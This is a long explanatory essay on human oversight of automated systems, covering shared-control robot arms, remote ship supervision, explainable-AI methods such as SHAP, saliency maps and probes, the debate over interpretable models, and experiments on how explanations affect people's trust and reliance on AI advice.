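Control doesn't always pass from one side to the other. Some robot arms for people with limited movement blend the user's joystick commands with their own. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, studied an arm that guesses which object the user is reaching for and helps to steer towards it. Its movement is

u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

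where u_h is the human's command, u_r is the robot's, and α runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the robot's confidence in its guess. Suppose the user steers left towards a cup at 10 cm a second, while the robot has wrongly settled on a bottle to the right and steers towards that at the same speed. If α is 0.7, the arm moves right at 4 cm a second, against the user's command. A user who can't see the robot's guess may not know whether to push harder, wait or start again.

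Belsare and colleagues had 25 people from a university campus use the arm to put groceries on shelves and sort recycling. The simpler visual display drew a box around the object the robot inferred was the goal. The more detailed one drew boxes around every candidate and showed the robot's confidence in each. One spoken version announced the current guess, and another announced the percentages for the more likely candidates. The guessing and steering software stayed the same throughout.

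All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time in which the robot inferred the user's goal correctly and reduced how often the inferred goal changed, with no significant differences among them. So users benefited from seeing the robot's inferred goal, but seeing the full range of probabilities didn't consistently help further. This makes sense for the task, because users already know which object is right and only have to notice a wrong guess and steer against it.

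Trust followed a different pattern. Only the single box raised it significantly over no feedback, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7, and only in the recycling task, where the table was more cluttered. Preferences also shifted with clutter. In the shelving task, 52 per cent of participants liked the fuller visual display best and 24 per cent the single box. In the recycling task, 16 per cent preferred the fuller display and 48 per cent the single box. One participant who had liked seeing the confidence figures in the shelving task didn't look at them during the recycling.

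### Supervising ships from the shore

The operator of an autonomous ship may be hundreds of kilometres away. Zhang and colleagues distinguish remote supervision, in which someone on shore watches and steps in when necessary, from remote control, in which that person steers. The supervisor's main decision is whether to switch to control, and they can err by taking over unnecessarily, taking over at the wrong time, or failing to take over when needed.

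Operators on shore also lose what sailors call ship sense, which comes from feeling the vessel move and looking out of the window. Cameras only partly replace it. In one simulator experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, an operator handled an encounter first with radar alone, then with radar and a camera that had a limited field of view. With the camera, the operator chose a more cautious manoeuvre, slowing down before turning sharply, and said that a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier and better assessment.

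Several displays in the review show risk on the navigation chart. Software can calculate how close each nearby ship will come and in how many minutes. Five colours, from no hazard to extreme danger, let an operator spot the urgent case without comparing figures. Another design surrounds the ship with coloured sectors to show where it has room to manoeuvre. This is close to an ecological display, because it shows the operator what actions are possible and it would still be useful after the automation had failed. Zhang and colleagues caution that most guidelines for improving trust and transparency on such ships rest on subjective experience rather than experiments.

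A good chart is less useful when an operator must divide attention among several ships. Under one proposal, an operator would supervise up to six ships in quiet open water, inspecting each for about ten minutes every hour. Each ship would then go unwatched for 50 minutes at a time, during which it would travel 12.5 nautical miles at 15 knots. Many takeovers would begin with an alarm about a ship the operator hadn't thought about for most of an hour. The screen would need to show what had changed since the last inspection and how long was left to act, and both matter more at that point than a full account of the autopilot's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues doubt that one person could manage six ships, because operators already have difficulty monitoring even one with current interfaces.

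### How much detail is too much?

Wang (2023), in *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design*, tested the effect of interface detail in a simulated wilderness search with drones. Participants assigned search areas and planned drone routes with help from autonomous agents, whose workings appeared on the screen in more or less detail. In the first study, participants rated the agents as more transparent as the display gave more detail, but the ratings fell with the most detailed display. Trust rose at first and then levelled off as detail increased. Participants made their most accurate decisions with the most detailed display, but also their slowest.

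People made their best decisions with the display they found less transparent, provided they had time to use it. An operator planning the next day's search might well choose it, but one with half a minute to deal with a stray aircraft would not.

The best level of detail varies. In Wang's second study, people rated the most detailed display as the most transparent and trusted the agents most when they used it. A version that adjusted the detail to each person's current trust built trust about as fast and to about the same level, while showing less information overall. This method is useful if the agents deserve the trust, but it would speed up overtrust if they don't.

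Zhang and colleagues propose that a ship's display should vary the detail, timing and form of its explanations according to the risk and to estimates of the operator's workload and trust. This could reduce clutter at busy moments, but only if the estimates are right. Operators would also have to find information on a screen that changes just when they need it quickly.

Extra detail can also take more effort to process without helping the operator. The human factors researcher Amanda Bond compared three levels of transparency and found that participants became overwhelmed as transparency increased, while their performance and situation awareness did not change. Most of the experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review found no such increase in effort, so the design of the display and the demands of the task probably matter more than the amount of information.

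In some cases it is better to show the operator almost nothing. Skraaning and colleagues cite electronic stability control in cars, which silently corrects a loss of traction and saves thousands of lives a year. A driver in a skid has no time to study what the system is doing, and rarely needs to take over from it. Boeing wrongly assumed that MCAS could also run reliably in the background. Hiding automation therefore seems defensible only when it is very reliable, even when its sensors fail, and when nobody has to step in for it.

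### When there is no time to review

A clear display can shorten only part of a takeover. Suppose the coastal operator needs 8 seconds to notice the stray aircraft, 10 to read what it is doing, 7 to decide and 5 to enter a command. That uses up the whole half minute. Better graphics might cut the reading to 3 seconds, which would help, but if a second aircraft goes astray at the same time, the operator will still be too late for one of them.

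The war in Ukraine may be making this problem much worse. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in footage from drones and cameras. People still validate the targets, but the article warns that exhausted analysts may end up approving recommendations they can't meaningfully re-evaluate. If a careful check took five minutes, checking 12,000 assets would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 people working 40 hours each. Whether Ukrainian analysts are this overloaded depends on how many there are and how many of the assets they have to review. If there are too few analysts, they couldn't carefully check most of the assets even with a perfectly clear display.

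The article also describes the Octopus interceptor, which can destroy an incoming drone without a person approving each intercept. It argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could cost more lives than letting the system fire under rules that people set beforehand. With such a fast system, a display could at best help a supervisor prevent a second mistake. Preventing the first would depend on decisions made before launch, such as where the interceptor may fly and what it may attack.

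## Why are learned models hard to explain, and how faithful are the explanations?

Before launching an interceptor that fires without approval, people have to predict what its software will treat as a target. If that software is a learned model, they can inspect every number in it and still not know how it will classify an unfamiliar object.

### Secrecy, training and scale

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity. Suppose one of the search drones uses a neural network to find people in the water. The manufacturer may keep the network secret to protect its business, the operator may lack the training to read it, or it may work in a way that even the engineers who built it cannot follow. Disclosure would end the secrecy, and an expert adviser could make up for the lack of training, but neither would make it possible to follow how the network works.

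ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, is opaque even though anyone can download it. It has about 25 million weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an image. Reading them all at one per second would take more than nine months and probably wouldn't help the reader predict how the network will classify a new photograph.

A neural network is hard to explain because nobody decides what any particular unit in it should respond to. The network passes an image through layers of these simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. During training, a program runs many labelled examples through the network and repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the errors.

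Each output therefore depends on a great many weights acting together, and no single weight makes the drone detect people. One unit may respond to orange fabric, wet rock and the edges of waves, a mixture that matches no human concept. The model also has no written rules to consult. The National Academies contrast these models with early expert systems such as MYCIN, which could explain a conclusion by listing the chain of rules behind it. Those explanations were often long and gave people more than they wanted to know, but they showed the rules the program had used.

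### Dividing the score among the inputs

*Feature attribution* gives each input a share of the credit for a model's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed a popular version, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses Shapley values, which game theorists developed to divide a payoff among cooperating players.

Take a simplified detector that uses only heat and shape, and gives a score between 0 and 1 for whether an object is a person:

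| Features available | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| Heat only | 0.5 |
| Shape only | 0.3 |
| Heat and shape | 0.9 |

Heat raises the score by 0.4 if it is added first (from 0.1 to 0.5) and by 0.6 if it is added after shape (from 0.3 to 0.9). Heat's attribution is the average, 0.5. Shape raises the score by 0.2 if it is added first and by 0.4 after heat, so its attribution is 0.3. The two attributions add up to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

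The general formula does the same for any number of features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, F is the full set of features, and the sum runs over every group S of features without i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in score when i is added to S. With two features, each ordering counts for half.

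Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output by adding up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The numbers add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more.

The attributions don't show an operator whether the detector is right or how it combines the features. A sun-warmed rock with the right outline would get the same score for the same reasons. Another detector could start at 0.1 and always add 0.5 for heat and 0.3 for shape, and its attributions for this object would be identical. But if spray blocks the heat signal, the original detector's score drops to 0.3, while the additive detector's drops only to 0.4. If the drone reports everything above 0.35, it would miss the person with the original detector but still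 report them with the additive one.

Attributions also don't reliably show what would happen if an input changed. Suppose a detector's score depends on temperature alone and averages 0.3 over the training images. The score peaks at 0.9 for an object at 32°C, then falls by 0.05 for each extra degree, because hotter objects are usually engines. At 36°C the score is 0.7, so temperature gets an attribution of +0.4, yet warming the object further would lower the score. At 44°C the score is 0.3, so the attribution is zero, although the score still changes with every degree.

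Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general version of this. For models about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, people who rely only on SHAP or a similar method can, in the worst case, do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output would respond to a changed input. Researchers in one clinical trial study made this mistake. They took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the result for patient survival, which doesn't follow in general. The theorem doesn't cover simple linear models, and extra assumptions about a model can make the inference valid. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then running the model many times with the relevant input changed.

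Most models can't run with an input such as heat missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other data and averages the results. To keep the calculation manageable, programs often assume that the features vary independently. If heat and shape usually go together, this assumption produces combinations that weren't in the training data, such as cold swimmers, and the model's outputs for them affect the attributions. The number of feature groups also doubles with every extra feature, from four for two features to more than a million for 20, so most programs estimate the attributions from a sample of the groups.

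Other attribution methods use shortcuts. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. For an image, gradient methods calculate how much the output would change with a very small change to each individual pixel. The pixel scores can be laid over the image as a heatmap, called a *saliency map*.

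### Changed inputs, similar cases and readable models

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, describes two common alternatives to attribution. One is the *counterfactual explanation*, which gives a small change to the input that would have led to a different output. To find one, a program alters the input and reruns the model, searching for the smallest change that crosses the decision threshold.

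If the two-feature detector reports a person above 0.6, removing either heat or shape would stop the report, since the score would fall to 0.3 without heat or 0.5 without shape. With a threshold of 0.4, only removing heat would stop it. The Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.3 in both cases, so they can't show this difference. A counterfactual is also easy to check, because anyone with access to the model can make the change and see what happens. But many changes may produce the same result, some of them physically impossible, and a person who sees only one may take it for the only reason.

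An *example-based explanation* shows cases from the data that resemble the current one and led to similar outputs. The program needs some measure of similarity, perhaps the distance between the internal signals that two images produce in the network. The operator might see three earlier photographs that the detector scored highly as swimmers. If one of them actually shows a seal, the operator has reason to doubt the current detection. But the photographs don't show which shared feature mattered, and the network may never have compared the new image with them.

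Developers can avoid the need for a separate explanation by using a model that people can read directly. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) sorts such models by what makes them readable. A person can work through a small decision tree from start to finish. A linear model can be separated into parts, with one weight per input. A nearest-neighbour model follows a simple procedure, finding the most similar past cases and copying their answers. Those cases are a faithful explanation of the model's answer because the model bases its answer on them.

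One of the most successful readable models is the *Explainable Boosting Machine*, or EBM. It learns a curve for each feature and adds up the values from these curves. It can also learn a small table for a pair of features. It would need one to copy the heat and shape detector, because 0.2 of that detector's score appears only when heat and shape are both present. An operator could see from an EBM's wind curve at what speed the model starts to favour turning back.

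### How can anyone tell whether an explanation is faithful?

For most networks, nobody has a correct explanation to check others against. *XAI-Units* (2025), which describes a set of tests for attribution methods, says this is why most measures of attribution quality give only a rough comparison between methods. Researchers have mostly looked for indirect evidence, often by damaging the model or the input and checking whether the explanation changes as it should.

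Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known tests of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output end. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. Maps from the plain gradient and from a method called GradCAM did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces the output back to the pixels, stayed almost the same even when the network was entirely random.

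Some methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, but whether a pixel counted for or against the bird no longer had any consistent relation to how it had counted before. Someone judging by eye could easily have missed this change.

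In another test, they shuffled the training labels and trained the network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, though its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. Its maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects without any training. A neat outline around a swimmer is therefore weak evidence that the search drone's network has recognised a person, because a network that cannot recognise people might produce the same outline.

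Later work has made these tests look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and its maps looked different from those of a random network, so it passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) found that maps made of random noise score very well, because the test rewards any map that changes. A method that ignores the model's weights on a given task is no use for finding faults in that model, but passing the test is weak evidence that a method is faithful.

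Researchers also test explanations by deleting the pixels that a map ranks highest and measuring how fast the model's score falls. A faster fall is supposed to mean a more faithful map. The difficulty, again, is choosing what to replace the deleted pixels with. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods this way on over 2,000 photographs, filling the gaps with black, noise, blurred surroundings and other substitutes. The ranking changed greatly with the filling, so a developer could make a favoured method look good by choosing a filling that suits it.

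Two methods of explaining a model can disagree about which input matters most, even when the model is linear and its calculation is fully visible. Suppose pixel A has a weight of 2 and a value of 0.1, and pixel B has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 0.8. Setting A to zero lowers the output by 0.2 and setting B to zero lowers it by 0.4, so B seems more important. Adding random noise that averages 0.5 to A raises the output by 1.0 on average, while adding it to B raises the output by 0.25, so A seems more important. Both results are correct, because the first method measures how much each pixel's current value contributes to the output and the second measures how much the output shifts when the pixel changes.

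The reverse test starts from a blank or scrambled image and adds the highest-ranked pixels back. Its rankings were steadier, but Picard and colleagues found that 80 per cent of the score came from images very unlike those the network was trained on. The test may mostly measure how quickly a method gets back to images like those in the training data.

Different measures of faithfulness often conflict. The review *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures agreed only weakly, and the method that one measure ranked highest often ranked lowest on another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

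Two of these measures are easy to compare on an invented detector. *Sufficiency* asks how far the score falls if the model keeps only the features named in the explanation, and a smaller fall is better. *Comprehensiveness* asks how far it falls if the model loses those features, and a larger fall is better. Suppose the detector now uses heat, shape and movement, and scores 0.9 with all three. One explanation names heat and another names shape:

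| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Score without it | Fall when keeping only it (lower is better) | Fall when removing it (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Shape | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Heat is the more faithful explanation by sufficiency, because heat alone is nearly enough for the detection. Shape is more faithful by comprehensiveness, because shape and movement can make up for missing heat, but heat and movement can't fully make up for missing shape.

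Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts don't show that one measure is broken. Requiring an explanation to "accurately reflect the model" leaves open what the explanation claims, which comparisons would test that claim and how to combine the results. People have to settle those points based on the explanation's purpose. They examined the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to list the principal reasons. They found that the legal setting justified some of the choices in one bank's procedure for picking those reasons and left others open.

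The same approach would help with the drone. If the heat camera has just failed, the operator needs to know how much the detector loses without heat, which is what comprehensiveness measures. An operator deciding whether to send a boat based on a heat reading alone would want sufficiency instead. A manual that only describes the explanations as "faithful" would not help with either decision.

### The case for readable models

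Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models people can understand for such decisions, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched the original model in every case would have to be the model itself, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, a person looking at a particular case can't tell whether that case is in the other 10 per cent.

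Matching a model's outputs doesn't make an explanation faithful either, because the explanation may use features the model doesn't. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists approximated its scores with a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other factors that correlate with race, so the simple model could describe a real pattern in the scores but misrepresent how COMPAS calculates them.

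Explanations can also omit too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look almost the same. Each map shows where the relevant pixels are, but not how the network uses them to arrive at the label.

Rudin's argument about outside information applies most directly to operators. COMPAS doesn't take into account how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the model would see the omission and could correct for it. Similarly, an operator who knows that a drone's wind sensor has been reading high can adjust for it only if they can see how the model uses wind. Complicated models also give people more chances to enter data wrongly. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if people mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of cases will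 contain at least one error.

Rudin also proposes a rule, summarised in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no readable model is about as accurate. According to the review, such a rule would end nearly all use of opaque models for these decisions.

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is too broad. It applies to a simple model that stands in for a complex one, but not to a counterfactual. "Without heat, the score would be 0.3" is exactly true of the detector, and a developer can quickly confirm it, though it covers very little of what the detector does. Rudin's other arguments don't depend on this claim, but her proposal depends on whether readable models are accurate enough.

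### Do readable models lose accuracy?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as age, temperature or fuel level. A readable three-rule model that used only age and past crimes predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, different algorithms performed within 1 per cent of each other on the same data. Performance improved more when the team could interpret the results, find errors in the data and try again.

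Two comparisons suggest that choosing a readable model need not mean a large loss of accuracy. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven readable models that add up curves, as explainable boosting machines (EBMs) do, with seven commonly used models on 20 sets of tabular data, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, in which opaque models were more accurate but the loss from using a readable one was limited.

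The loss looks larger against the strongest opaque models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of model, most of them heavily tuned, on 51 tables of real-world data. It rated them with chess's Elo system, in which a larger gap means more expected wins. The best EBM version scored 1292, well above the best linear model at 919 and ahead of tuned random forests, which combine many decision trees. But the top neural network scored 1569, which implies it would beat the EBM on about five tables out of six.

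Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins but not by how much, so Erickson and colleagues also measured how much lower the error of the best model on each table was. On average, it was 14.4 per cent lower than the EBM's and 6.4 per cent lower than the top network's. If error meant the number of mistakes, for every 80 mistakes by the best model, the EBM would make about 93 and the network about 85. The extra mistakes could be acceptable in return for a model people can read, but they could matter a lot if each one is a missed swimmer. The nearest-neighbour model, whose examples are faithful by design, came last by a wide margin.

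The opaque models have since improved. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that the strongest version of this pretrained network beats every model outside its own family by more than 200 Elo points on the same benchmark. Rudin would object that all these comparisons use fixed datasets, so no one can improve the data after reading the model. The objection is fair, but readable models would have to gain a lot from such improvements to close the gap.

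Readable models also have practical drawbacks. Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, but didn't test any opaque ones. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data, were best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, so developers may have to try several. The methods that do the most to keep a model small also took much longer to train.

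For most autonomous systems, the larger problem is that this evidence comes from tabular data. TabArena leaves out images, text, data that change over time, and control problems that engineers now solve with programs that learn by trial and error. These make up most of a drone's work. *Transparent AI* (2025) predicts a larger accuracy gap where data have very many dimensions and subtle patterns. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but she thinks developers can make vision models somewhat readable without losing accuracy.

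An aircraft can use a readable model for some tasks and a neural network for others. Deciding when to turn back depends on a few meaningful numbers, such as battery charge, distance and wind, so a readable model should do well. The operator would also benefit from being able to correct it. Finding a swimmer in a camera image probably needs a neural network. If the network passes its result to a readable planner, the operator can at least see how much a doubtful detection affected the route.

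### Reading the signals inside a network

Researchers have also tried to interpret the network itself, which is difficult mainly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller-scale learning program meant to separate them. Researchers record the network's internal signals on many inputs, then train the autoencoder to rebuild each set of signals from a few patterns in a long list. They label each pattern based on the inputs that activate it, such as "orange fabric". To test the label, they strengthen or suppress the pattern and see whether the network's output changes as expected.

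This can work well on a small scale. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network for tabular data that uses sparse autoencoders to make it readable. The network outperformed the usual readable models on nearly all the datasets tested. It matched the opaque models on some datasets and was slightly behind the best of them on another. Comparisons with other recent neural networks are less certain, because their developers trained and tested them differently.

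Large language models are much harder to explain. In the 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal patterns for Texas that led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced these with patterns for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is stronger evidence than a saliency map because the researchers changed a supposed intermediate step and correctly predicted the new output.

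But the method gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They were also studying a simplified replacement for parts of the model, which captured only some of its calculations, so their explanations might not be faithful to the model itself. Anthropic said at the time that understanding the results took a few hours of human work, even for prompts of a few dozen words.

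The labels may also be less useful than they look. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on more than 100 datasets and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods for detecting particular properties of a text from a model's internal signals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had similarly disappointing results that year when it tried to detect harmful requests, and made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

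The simpler method in both cases was a *probe*, a small classifier that developers train to recognise one thing from a network's internal signals. For the search drone, they could collect the signals from thousands of correct and mistaken detections, then train a probe to tell the two kinds apart. The probe could warn that a detection's signals resembled those of earlier mistakes, but it wouldn't explain why a detection was wrong.

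### What could reach an operator in time?

Probes are the most likely of these tools to help during a mission, because they take very little computing and can run whenever the network does. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), by János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes probes for detecting misuse of Gemini models. The researchers say their findings informed probes now in public use, but they also found that probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones. A drone's operator would need a probe most in fog, but one trained on clear-weather footage might similarly fail there.

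A probe is itself a learned model, so the operator also has to judge how far to trust its warnings. A warning would be most useful if it came with a plain instruction, such as "check the camera image before sending a boat", and a record of how often the probe's warnings had been right in similar weather.

Attributions and counterfactuals are sometimes quick to compute, but a busy operator has little time to read them. An operator with half a minute might be able to use a short explanation such as "detected mainly by heat", provided developers had already tested that it matches how the detector behaves. Finding out whether it improves the operator's decision would take separate experiments on people.

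Tracing a network's internal steps is work for developers and evaluators, at least while it takes hours per case, but operators can still benefit from the results. If developers find that the drone's detector depends heavily on orange fabric, they can retrain it or tell crews before the flight that it may miss a swimmer in dark clothing. They should also confirm the finding by running the detector on photographs of the same swimmers in different coloured clothing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test, which doesn't require understanding the network.

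## What do explanations of learned models do to people's trust and decisions?

An explanation such as "detected mainly by heat" can describe a detector's behaviour exactly without helping the operator make a better decision about whether to send a boat. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving people the same advice with and without them, then comparing how much people trust the advice and how often they decide correctly. Two recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, found small effects on both.

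### A weak link with trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between a system's explainability and its users' trust. The square of that correlation, less than 4 per cent, is the share of the variation in trust that is associated with explainability. If trust and explainability both followed bell curves, about 56 in 100 users of the more explainable half of systems would report above-average trust, compared with 50 if there were no link.

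Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract and weak in their analysis. Weak is more accurate, because the correlation falls within the 0.1 to 0.3 range that their scale defines as weak. The results also varied widely between studies, and chance accounts for only about a fifth of that variation. The reported spread suggests that the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4, depending on the setting.

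Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. The correlation rises just as much when users become more confident in bad advice as when they become more confident in good advice, so it is evidence about how much trust users feel, not whether that trust is warranted. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because people who already trust a system may rate its explanations as clearer.

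### A small gain in accuracy

Haag pooled experiments that measured decisions rather than attitudes. Participants did classification tasks, in which they chose between fixed options, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a mushroom is edible. The main comparison, with 7,706 participants, is between AI advice with and without an explanation. Haag reports the gain in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores typically differ. The last column below converts the gain into percentage points of accuracy, assuming one standard deviation is 10 points.

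| Comparison | Gain (standard deviations) | Gain if one standard deviation is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 | 5.2 |
| Explained against unexplained advice, all studies | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| The same, studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.5 |
| The same, studies with some concerns | 0.11 | 1.1 |
| The same, studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 2.8 |

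A study has a higher risk of bias if, for example, the paper doesn't explain how people were assigned to groups, or many participants were dropped before the analysis. Explanations seemed to help less in studies with a lower risk of bias, so even 0.09 may be too high. The low-risk studies don't rule out a small benefit, since their results fit anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 0.14.

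People given advice with an explanation did much better than people given no advice, but most of that gain probably came from the advice rather than the explanation.

No type of explanation did reliably better than the others. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance. Haag suggests that an explanation's effect depends on how well it fits the task. A counterfactual might help someone learning how a loan model works but only slow down someone sorting photographs. This interpretation is plausible, but the meta-analysis didn't test it.

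An average gain near zero could mean that people ignore explanations, or that explanations help when the advice is right and do harm when it is wrong. Several experiments have found the second pattern.

### Explanations that persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier experiments reporting benefits from explanations, the AI was usually much more accurate than the participants. Anything that made people agree with it more often would have improved their scores, so Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI and unaided people did about equally well.

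The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Some participants worked alone, some saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or argued for an answer to a logic question.

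On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either, at 89 per cent. Those who also saw highlights explaining the AI's answer were right 88 per cent of the time. Explanations, including those written by an expert, didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence on any of the three tasks.

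The totals combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw an explanation for the AI's answer did better when that answer was right and worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead improved accuracy when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot most of these mistakes themselves, and relied on the AI less after seeing them.

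One remedy is to show the case against the advice as well. Bansal and colleagues tried this when the AI was unsure, and people agreed with it less often in those cases. But their accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because people can doubt an answer without knowing which one is right. *Confirmation bias* (2025), however, reports that when a language model's own guess was wrong, people who saw its arguments for both possible answers were more accurate than people who saw none, though this came from an exploratory analysis.

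Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, so persuasion is a bigger concern. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether students would pass a class or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw its explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

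Even with a neutral explanation, people followed the prediction significantly more often than with none, and much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. None of the explanation styles improved people's accuracy. The extremely persuasive style didn't increase reliance further, and people took longer to decide with it.

Feedback on a model's accuracy seems to offer some protection against misplaced trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models persuaded people of false answers to scientific reasoning questions, but less effectively when people could see how accurate the model had been. Even people who recognised that a model was unreliable couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. A drone crew would get this kind of feedback when a boat reached the spot and found a seal rather than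 a swimmer, but it would rarely learn of swimmers that the detector missed.

### When checking is cheaper than starting again

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice because checking it often isn't worth the effort. If an AI answers a question about a long passage and then explains its answer in another paragraph, checking the explanation takes about as much work as answering the question, so people may reasonably skip the check. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

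They tested this with mazes that each had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the correct exit 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route always went through a wall.

In the first of five studies, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes but reduced it on the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. In a maze that size, checking whether a coloured line crosses a wall is much quicker than finding the way out.

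The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong answers as they did with no explanation, because they had to trace every step on the maze themselves. Another version showed the route as a line that turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong answer with this version, but only 15 people saw it.

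People also checked more when it paid to. A simplified version of the argument is that checking is worthwhile when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, L is the loss from accepting wrong advice, and c is the cost of checking. In one study, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a reliable check is worth 0.2 cents at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher. Overreliance fell when the bonus was larger, as the argument predicts.

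The highlighted route works because it is evidence about the maze as well as an account of what the AI did. A line from the start to an exit that crosses no walls proves the answer even if the AI found the exit some other way, so the explanation can be useful without being faithful. Most explanations of learned models don't provide this kind of proof. If a saliency map highlights a patch of sea, the operator still has to decide whether the patch contains a swimmer, so the map saves effort only if finding the patch was the hard part.

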